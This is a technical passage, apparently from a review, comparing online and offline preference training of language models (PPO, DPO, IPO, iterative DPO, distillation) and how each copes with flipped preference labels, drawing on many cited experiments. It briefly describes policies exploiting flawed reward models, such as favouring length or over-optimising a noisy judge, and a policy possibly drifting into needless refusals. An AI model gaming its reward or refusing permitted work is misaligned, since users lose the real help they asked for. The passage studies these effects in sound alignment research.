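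*PLC-DPO* (2026) attributes DPO's trouble with noise to its treatment of every label as reliable. That is true, but the reward-model loss treats labels the same way. The difference is that the gradient in offline DPO directly changes the probabilities of the two responses in the pair, while in an online method it changes a reward model, which then scores other responses.

In each round of an online method, the policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, the judge ranks them, and the loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The policy doesn't train on a mislabelled response unless it generates something similar. Each of the judge's scores depends on many labelled pairs, so one wrong label should matter little if most similar pairs are labelled correctly.

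The policy's training labels are therefore wrong as often as the judge is wrong about fresh responses, which may be more or less often than the original labels were wrong. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, a reward model trained with 40% of labels flipped misranked only 14% of test pairs. But a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Skywork-Reward at the same flip rate misranked 39% of the pairs in RewardBench, which is nearly the flip rate itself. Both figures come from fixed test pairs, and the error rate on a policy's own responses could be higher.

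*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) points out that a judge trained on a dataset cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset did. If label flips have destroyed the evidence that one kind of answer is better than another, no number of new samples will restore it. Sampling can only change how well training uses the evidence that is left.

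The judge's errors are also more repeatable than random flips. Random flips on similar pairs partly cancel because they point in both directions, but a judge that overrates long answers does so every time, and a policy trained on its rankings will learn to write long answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, even without added noise, responses grew longer during online training because a respected public reward model favoured length.

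Many online methods generate several responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. These two are likely to differ more in quality than a random pair, so their ranking is more likely to be right. But the highest-scoring response is also the one whose score is most likely to be too high. Sampling could therefore make training more or less robust to wrong labels, depending on how accurate the judge is and how hard the policy optimises against it.

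### The same loss with and without fresh samples

The most thorough attempt to isolate sampling is by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. IPO takes the same implicit reward margin as DPO but pulls it towards a fixed target instead of raising it without limit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

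The comparison uses IPO instead of PPO because PPO needs on-policy samples and has no natural offline version. Using IPO both online and offline removes the optimiser and the value model from the comparison, but the results then concern IPO and apply to PPO only by extension.

The experiments covered four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For each, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels and treated it as the gold judge. They used it to relabel all the training pairs and did not flip any of the new labels, so the data contained no wrong labels by its standard.

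Offline training used these relabelled pairs directly. For online training, a smaller preference model was first trained on the same pairs, and then ranked pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. The preference model and both policies each had 770 million parameters. The gold judge scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. The baseline was strong because it had been trained online with the gold judge.

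Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither would look better merely because its settings let the policy move further. They measured win rate and KL at many points in training and compared the resulting curves. Under both kinds of training, win rate rose with KL and then fell as the policies over-optimised an imperfect training signal. At a given KL, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. They tried several settings for offline training but only one for online training, which gave offline training the better chance of finding a good configuration.

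Comparing policies at equal KL matters even more in a noise experiment. In theory, label flips shrink the rewards and keep the policy closer to its starting point, yet the PPO policy that Zhang and colleagues trained on noisy labels moved further than the clean one. If KL changes with the flip rate, a comparison at fixed $\beta$ mixes the effect of noise on quality with its effect on distance from the starting point. Policies at equal KL may still have used different amounts of compute, which Tang and colleagues did not try to equalise.

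### Five explanations for the online advantage

Online training exposes the policy to a wider variety of responses, so *data coverage* could explain why it outperforms offline training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the labels from the smaller preference model, and trained new policies offline on the same pairs, in either the original order or random order. In the original order, offline training reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. In random order, it performed little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to online training. Slight shuffling did not reduce performance.

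The shuffled run used the same responses and the same labels from the same learned judge as the online run. Only the order differed, so a policy early in training might see responses it would not write until much later. On most of the datasets, then, having a separate judge label the data was not enough to produce the online advantage, and the samples also had to be close to what the policy was writing at the time.

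*Response quality* did not explain the lead either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the final online policies, which had high win rates, and had the gold judge label them. The responses were better than those in the original data, and the labels were better than those the online run had used, but offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Correct labels evidently help little when the responses are far from what the policy writes.

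Further tests supported the same conclusion. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better than pairs taken entirely from later policies. Widening the quality gap between the two responses in a pair did not reliably help. The ordinary offline dataset was hard to improve on, probably because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses in every pair, so the data already resembled its output.

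The explanation based on *classification accuracy* is closest to the argument for an explicit reward model. A DPO or IPO policy can also classify preference pairs using its implicit reward, but it might do so less accurately than a separate preference model. The offline policies were indeed less accurate, peaking at about 70%, while the preference models reached 70% to 90% on their training data. The preference models were also more accurate on the responses generated during online training, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

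But among the offline policies, accuracy in classifying the dataset's pairs had almost no correlation with win rate. The online policies classified those pairs slightly worse than chance and still wrote better responses than the offline policies, which classified 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly. Both kinds of training also made the dataset's winning responses less likely over time, and offline training did so more. An offline policy can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of the winning response, as long as it lowers that of the losing response more. This improves its ranking of the pair without making it write anything like the winning response.

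If the DPO scores that Kong and colleagues reported are ranking accuracies, they are therefore weak evidence about how well those policies would write.

To test whether the type of loss was responsible, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the winning response alone, which does not penalize the losing response. Online training still did better than offline training except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the two did about equally well. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online data worked as well as online training. Coverage could therefore explain the gap for simple fine-tuning but not for IPO. It may not explain the gap for DPO either, because DPO's loss also penalizes the losing response.

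Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model as the judge. As policy size increased, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed more on two of the three tasks. Much larger policies might learn well from any data with good coverage, but three sizes are too few to tell.

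### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied more directly how up to date the samples were. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss on responses from a copy of the model, which they updated to the latest weights every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, offline when the copy is never updated, and "semi-online" in between.

One task was mathematics, where a program checked the final answer. The other was following instructions from real users, where the reward model Athene-RM-8B ranked the responses. All runs on a given task, including the offline run, used the same source of labels. Some runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. No labels were flipped.

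| Training | Steps between updates of the generating copy | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | no updates | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 46% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval answers, with a correction for length. About half of online DPO's improvement therefore depended on updating the samples. An explicit reward model cannot explain the difference between offline and online DPO, because both AlpacaEval runs used the same one and the mathematics runs used none.

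The samples could be somewhat out of date. Updating the copy every 10 steps worked about as well as updating it every step. On mathematics, even 100 steps made no clear difference, but on the instruction task, training with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless.

GRPO did no better than online DPO on mathematics and scored 7.9 points lower on AlpacaEval. GRPO is the closest of these methods to PPO, so the comparison suggests that a reinforcement learning algorithm adds little once DPO has fresh samples and the same rewards. However, the online runs used more compute than the offline run to generate responses, and the reference model stayed fixed in some runs and moved with the policy in others.

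The benefit of sampling also depends on the task. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built tasks in which the true reward depended only on response length. In one, shorter was always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset average, which the starting model produced very often. They trained a reward model on preference pairs, then used PPO to optimise against it with samples of varying staleness.

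When the best responses were rare, fresher samples led to faster learning and higher true reward. The effect was larger when most of the preference data consisted of artificially shortened responses, unlike anything the starting model would write. When the best responses were already common, fresher samples made almost no difference. Tajwar and colleagues also tested DPO on fresh samples ranked by the learned reward model. In both tasks where short responses were best, this method beat both offline DPO and PPO. In the average-length task, all the methods performed about equally. The labels came from the known reward, and none were flipped.

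These results may help explain why PPO showed no robustness advantage in the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues. The starting model in that experiment already wrote positive reviews often, so fresh samples probably added little.

### How much of PPO's lead sampling recovers

Xu and colleagues, whose well-tuned PPO beat DPO in every test, also tried to improve DPO by changing its data. Their main example is SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons. Each pair has one label for helpfulness and one for safety, and each response is marked safe or unsafe. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The model was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the results with SafeRLHF's official evaluation models and flipped no labels.

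| Method | Safety rate (%) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model before preference training | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO, better-matched starting model | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO, better-matched starting model | 99.6 | +4.47 |

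The helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released. Xu and colleagues got the better-matched starting model by fine-tuning Alpaca on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. This raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points without any new sampling. They attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the policy and the preference data. That is plausible, but the extra fine-tuning also taught the model to imitate safe answers, which would raise the safety rate even if mismatch didn't matter.

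Iterative DPO began by generating new responses with the better-matched model, ranking them with a learned reward model and training on the result. It then repeated the process with the latest policy as the new reference model. Two rounds matched PPO's safety rate, but helpfulness stayed far lower. After four rounds, helpfulness was 4.65 points below PPO's and 7.43 points below that of PPO run from the same starting model. It was also lower than before the first round, possibly because the policy learned to refuse or give cautious answers, which are safe but of little use, although PPO avoided this problem.

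Iterative DPO adds an explicit reward model and a moving reference model as well as on-policy sampling, so its gains cannot be attributed to sampling alone. Separating these effects would require further runs, such as one that relabels the fixed pairs with the same reward model.

On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closed part of the gap between DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues scored the outputs with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that they used only for evaluation. The average scores were 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so by this measure iterative training closed 63% of the gap. GPT-4's direct comparisons suggest a smaller share. PPO won 42% and lost 30% against DPO, and won 36% and lost 28% against iterative DPO, so its net lead fell from 12 points to 8.

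Iterative DPO didn't help on programming problems. On the easiest problems in the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter code model solved 38.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Test cases supplied the labels for DPO and the rewards for PPO, so neither method used a learned reward model and the feedback was nearly perfect. PPO's ten-point lead over DPO must therefore come from something else, perhaps the optimiser. Sampling could still explain part of the lead, because the DPO pairs came from the base model and, where that model found no correct program, from the dataset's solutions.

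Xu and colleagues found that DPO improved after they removed "noisy" pairs from SafeRLHF. In these pairs, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, but the labels were not flipped. When both responses are unsafe, the label correctly identifies the less harmful one, but DPO still pushes the policy towards an unsafe response. Removing the pairs of unsafe responses raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and helpfulness from −1.62 to +2.46. Removing the pairs of safe responses as well raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86, because those pairs taught the model to be helpful. The experiment shows that DPO is sensitive to the choice of training pairs, but it did not test sensitivity to wrong labels.

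### Why responses outside the dataset matter

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical account of the online advantage in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that both methods learn rewards equally well on responses from the reference model, with an average squared error of $\varepsilon_r$. They then examine how much that error can hurt the final policy, whose responses differ from the reference model's.

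The answer depends on coverage, the largest value that the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ can take. If the ratio is large, the policy can favour responses that are rare in the data, where the learned reward may be badly wrong. For offline DPO, the guarantee needs a bound $C_{\text{all}}$ on this ratio for every possible policy. For online RLHF, a bound $C_{\text{near}}$ for policies close to the reference model is enough, because the KL penalty on fresh samples keeps the policy there. If the learned reward never exceeds $R'$ in size, the KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. The loss relative to the best policy is then at most of the order of

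$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\ \ \text{for offline DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}\ \ \text{for online RLHF},$$

and $C_{\text{near}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$.

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy can minimise it while mostly writing responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, the third of which the reference model never writes. The data contain a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, although there is no evidence that the third is any good. Under PPO, the KL penalty would rule that policy out.

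Song and colleagues assumed no label flips, but their bounds suggest how noise could produce a positive robustness gap. Flipped labels increase $\varepsilon_r$. If they double $\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$, both bounds double, and the offline bound grows more because it was already larger. These are worst-case bounds, and real losses may be far below them. The argument also assumes that noise increases the reward error equally in both methods, which is one of the points in dispute.

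Experiments with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) show that fresh samples can help even when they are unlabelled. HyPO applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and uses samples from the current policy only to calculate a KL penalty. The experiments compared it with DPO on TL;DR over three random seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69.0 to 49.0. PPO still had higher win rates in comparable experiments.

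HyPO would be a useful addition to a noise experiment. It would train on the same flipped pairs as offline DPO and has no reward model to average out the errors, so if its performance fell less than DPO's as the flip rate rose, the cause would have to be its KL penalty on fresh samples. When Song and colleagues trained both methods for five passes over the data, HyPO drifted less from the reference model. Repeated passes give a model the most opportunity to memorise wrong labels, so the same penalty might limit that damage, but nobody appears to have tested this.

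### From a clean advantage to a robustness gap

An advantage on clean labels does not show that sampling makes a method more robust. If $S_{\text{on}}$ and $S_{\text{off}}$ are the scores of online and offline versions of the same method, the definition of the robustness gap can be rearranged as

$$G(\varepsilon) = \big[S_{\text{on}}(\varepsilon) - S_{\text{off}}(\varepsilon)\big] - \big[S_{\text{on}}(0) - S_{\text{off}}(0)\big]$$

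The gap is the amount by which the online advantage grows when labels become noisy. If an online method leads by ten points on clean labels, it must lead by more than ten on noisy ones for the gap to be positive. Tang, Lanchantin, Tajwar, Song, Xu and their colleagues all measured the online advantage without deliberate label flips and found it to be positive in most settings, but none of them measured it with deliberate flips.

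A positive gap becomes impossible at high flip rates. When half of the labels are wrong, neither method can be expected to beat the starting model. If both match it, the online advantage is zero and the gap equals the negative of the clean advantage. An online method could do even worse, because it would be optimising against a judge whose scores are arbitrary. If the clean advantage is large, the gap could therefore be positive at 20% flips and negative at 45%.

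There is less evidence on how online methods behave when labels are wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on data with either 0% or 25% wrong labels, as judged by a larger gold reward model. They then used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against these reward models. With 25% wrong labels and a single reward model, the policy's gold score eventually fell while the score it was trained on kept rising. Preventing this required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was considerably worse.

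They reduced over-optimisation more effectively by training five reward models on the same mislabelled data, differing only in their random seeds, and giving each response the lowest of the five scores. A coefficient of 0.01 was then enough to prevent over-optimisation without notably reducing performance. With best-of-$n$ sampling, combining reward models improved the final score by about 30% on clean labels and up to 75% on noisy ones. Since all five models had learned from the same wrong labels, many of the errors that the policy exploited must have arisen by chance in a particular training run and were not an inevitable result of the noise. A PPO pipeline could therefore be much more robust with several reward models than with one.

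Coste and colleagues' results show that the robustness gap between PPO and DPO would depend on the KL coefficient, though they did not train a DPO policy and so did not measure the gap. When the coefficient is low, the PPO policy can exploit a noisy reward model more, and it could degrade more than the DPO policy.

Iterative DPO can also lose its advantage under noise. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 58.2 to 63.9 over successive rounds of training on HH with clean labels. With noisy labels, later rounds made the model noticeably worse, and at 30% noise the reward differences between preferred and rejected responses oscillated strongly. Each round starts from the policy that the previous one produced, so errors can accumulate. More sampling helped only when the labels were clean, which is the opposite of what a positive robustness gap requires.

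The outcome of such an experiment also depends on where the noise enters. An experimenter can flip labels once, in the judge's training data, or randomly flip the judge's rankings in each round. Flips made in each round are independent and tend to cancel over many samples, while a judge trained on flipped labels repeats the same errors, which the policy can exploit. Only flipping labels in the training data imitates the PPO pipeline, in which annotators make their errors before the reward model is trained.

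## How much the explicit reward model contributes

PPO's explicit reward model and DPO's language model are both fitted to the same comparisons with the same loss, so in either one, thousands of comparisons can outweigh a wrong label on any one of them. People who credit the explicit reward model with PPO's robustness usually point to this filtering of errors. The reward model can explain that robustness only if a separate scoring network generalises better from flawed labels than a language model's own probabilities do.

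### How correct labels outvote wrong ones

Suppose that random flips affect 30% of labels and that, without flips, every annotator would choose the same response in a certain pair. A single label is right 70% of the time. If nine people label the pair and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

| Labels pooled | Majority right at 20% flips | At 30% flips | At 40% flips |
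|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% | 65% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 73% |
| 25 | over 99% | 98% | 85% |

Pooling works at any flip rate below one half, but it takes more labels as the rate rises. At 40% flips, it takes about 40 labels to match the accuracy of nine labels at 30%.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a network has to average out label errors across different pairs. Suppose nine pairs each contrast a correct answer to a chemistry question with an incorrect one. If 30% of labels are flipped, six or seven of the nine will typically be right. Together, the labels will raise the score of correct answers in general, but only if the network represents what the pairs have in common. Otherwise it learns each label separately, including the two or three wrong ones.

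The implicit reward can pool in the same way, because an update on one pair changes parameters that the model also uses for every other pair. But either form of reward can fail to pool. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. DPO then drives the log-ratio between the labelled winner and loser towards infinity on every pair, even when the label is wrong. A larger β slows this down but doesn't change the limit, which may be why raising β did so little for DPO in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. An explicit reward model with a free parameter for each response would do the same, since it minimises the same loss. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from which pairs each kind of network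 treats as similar.

### What flips do to an explicit reward model

Explicit reward models can average out some label noise. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. One was based on DeBERTa, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and fell to chance only at 50%. These small drops are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because accuracy on HH-RLHF is low even with the original labels. The three-billion-parameter reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on those labels reached only 68%.

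The reward margin, the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses, shrank much sooner, halving at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. If a model fitted the recorded preferences exactly, its margin would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, so Gemma's scores evidently did not track those preferences closely. Someone who monitored only accuracy would miss most of this change, even though it affects the KL-penalised objective.

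Wu also found that noise raised the correlation between reward and response length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% of labels flipped. A reward model trained on pure noise therefore tends to give longer responses higher scores rather than scoring at random, and a PPO policy trained against it would probably learn to write longer responses.

Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. The result is still surprising, because the logistic loss gives a mislabelled clear pair more weight than a mislabelled close one. It also differs from Gao and colleagues' finding for DPO that concentrating errors on close pairs did no more damage than spreading them evenly.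 In their experiment, however, the correct label remained more likely than the wrong one on every pair. Wu made every label in the close group wrong, so no correct labels on similar pairs could offset the errors.

To see how the damage affected generated text, Wu used each reward model to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, scored its own choices higher as the number of candidates grew.

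*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, a dataset with graded labels. Replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. With binary labels, replacing half at random would amount to a flip rate of 25%, because half of the replacements would match the original labels by chance. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Skywork-Reward lost 14 points on the same benchmark at a flip rate of only 20%. Explicit reward models vary a lot in how well they tolerate noise.

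None of these experiments included an implicit reward. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, the implicit reward lost accuracy rapidly, but on different data and under a different kind of noise. Kong and colleagues probably compared explicit and implicit rewards on the same flipped pairs, but with one learning rate for every method.

### Changing only the form of the reward

More careful comparisons exist for clean labels. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both forms of reward from the same three chat models, using preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response first, on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. They repeated each run with three random seeds and did not flip any labels.

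The table below gives the explicit reward's accuracy minus the implicit reward's, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the training dataset, and the second is the average over the other datasets.

| Model | Trained on Arena | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | +0.7 / +3.0 | 0.0 / +4.4 | +2.7 / +3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | −2.1 / +1.0 | −3.6 / +2.0 | +2.6 / +1.3 |
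| Mistral-7B | −2.3 / +2.0 | +1.6 / +4.9 | −0.1 / +2.8 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit rewards were equally accurate, averaging about 77%. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in all nine cases, averaging 66.3% against 63.5% for the implicit reward. The gap varied by dataset. When Gemma-2B was trained on HH-RLHF, for instance, the implicit reward was about five points less accurate on two chat datasets but slightly more accurate on summaries.

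Lin and colleagues then used Gemma-2B to test two kinds of change separately. For a *prompt shift*, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For a *response shift*, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but tested on new responses from Llama-3-8B, generated before and after its preference training and labelled by GPT-4. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. Response shift is more relevant to PPO, because the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data as the policy learns.

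Tuning each form separately on UltraFeedback led to one pass over the data for the explicit reward and two for DPO. That difference is fair with clean labels. In a noise experiment, however, the second pass would make DPO memorise more of the wrong labels, and the resulting gap would not be due to the form of the reward.

To test whether the difference affects generated text, Lin and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with each form of reward as the judge. Each run started from the same DPO policy. The model generated eight responses to each new prompt, the judge picked the best and the worst, and the model trained on that pair.

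| Judge | DPO policy before iteration | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The percentages are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The explicit reward added 3.8 points over two rounds and the implicit reward added 1.0. Both runs used on-policy sampling and the DPO loss, so neither the sampling nor the loss can explain the difference.

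The form of the reward may not explain all of this benefit, because the implicit reward came from the same policy that was then trained. If this policy wrongly favors a response, that response is likely both to appear among its samples and to get a high score. An explicit reward model is a separate network with its own errors. Taking the implicit reward from a second, independently trained DPO model would show how much of the benefit comes from using a separate network to score responses.

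### Meaning and wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why implicit reward models generalise differently from explicit ones. They trained both kinds from six language models with one to eight billion parameters, using the same pairs and loss, and again flipped no labels. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, which contains solutions to mathematics problems.

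| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward, accuracy | Implicit reward, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
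| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues call the paraphrases, the translations and the second mathematics benchmark *token-level shifts*, because the responses resemble the training data in meaning but use different words or symbols. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model on all of these, and on the second mathematics benchmark it was barely better than guessing. Under *domain shifts*, where the subject changed, it did about as well or better.

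The two groups' results do not fully agree. For UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found a difference of more than ten points on held-out pairs from the training dataset, while Lin and colleagues found at most 2.7. The domain-shift result is also less secure than it appears in the table. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, the explicit reward led 83.0% to 71.7%. After training on Arena, the implicit reward led 73.6% to 62.0%. The advantage of either form seems to depend heavily on the data and the training settings.

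A smaller experiment shows the effect of wording more starkly. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models of about one billion parameters to prefer agreement. Both forms of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit reward favor disagreement when the wording was new.

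Their explanation starts from what a single training step does to other responses. A language model first turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which captures much of the meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from that representation. If training changes only this last stage, a step on a pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of another response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

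$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation. The score rises if $\bar y$ is closer in meaning to the winner than to the loser, even if it shares no words with either.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. When each response is a single token, the log-probability of token $v$ after prompt $x$ is $\langle u_v, h_x\rangle$ minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, where $u_v$ is the model's vector for $v$. Training on a pair changes only the vectors of the winning and losing tokens. For two tokens that never occur in the training data, the difference in implicit reward therefore stays at zero however long training lasts, and the model can only guess between them. Under the same assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that an explicit reward model can rank such tokens correctly if the representations separate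 good responses from bad ones.

With longer responses, the effect on $\bar y$ is a sum over every pairing of one of its tokens with a token from the training pair. Matching tokens push its reward in the right direction, but different tokens can push it the wrong way, particularly when either would fit in the other's place, because making one more likely leaves less probability for the other. Training a model to produce "great" can therefore make "excellent" less likely, which would explain the reversal on paraphrases. The derivation holds the hidden representations fixed, but the same pattern appeared in the experiments, where every parameter was trained.

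This makes the pooling argument more specific. When meaning determines which pairs support one another, correct labels on all similar answers count against a wrong label, however those answers are worded. When wording determines it, fewer correct labels do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explicit reward effectively pools nine labels for a judgement and an implicit reward pools three. Without flips, both are always right. At 30% flips, the explicit reward is right 90% of the time and the implicit reward 78%, a gap that clean labels would not reveal. Razin and colleagues did not test this, and wider pooling could also do harm. If annotators consistently reward a false kind of answer, a model that generalises by meaning will extend the mistake to every phrasing of it.

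Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation from Swamy and colleagues, that RLHF tends to beat DPO because judging a good response is easier than writing one and a DPO model has to do both. But a DPO model can learn to judge responses well without learning to write good ones, because its implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$, a model need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, that factor is 148. A model that originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore learn to recognise correct answers and still write one less than once in six million attempts.

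An experiment confirmed this using routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. A one-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, yet could not produce a single valid route. An explicit reward was 98.0% accurate at telling them apart. The difficulty of writing good responses may still explain why DPO policies perform worse than PPO policies, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

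### An explicit reward model without fresh samples

If pooling in the reward model protects a policy from wrong labels, it should do so even when the policy never trains on its own samples. Fisch and colleagues developed a method that makes this testable. They train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs, use it to score both responses in each pair, and then train the policy so that its implicit reward differences match the explicit ones:

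$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

This is called distillation because one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The original labels do not appear in the loss, so they affect the policy only through the reward model, as in PPO. The responses come from the fixed dataset, as in offline DPO.

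A wrong label would affect the two methods differently. Suppose 90% of annotators would prefer the first response in a pair, the flip rate is 30%, and the one recorded label is wrong. DPO's loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the worse response. A reward model that had pooled information well across pairs would score the better response about 0.66 higher, which is the log-odds of the recorded preference, and distillation would train the policy towards that margin. A reward model that had memorised the wrong label would pass the error on to the policy.

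Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on biased data without flipping labels. They trained a gold judge on TL;DR summaries and used it to relabel every pair, so all the labels were correct by its standard. They selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across sets. Longer summaries won 61% of the time in the full relabelled data, so a set in which they usually lost gives the misleading impression that shorter summaries are better.

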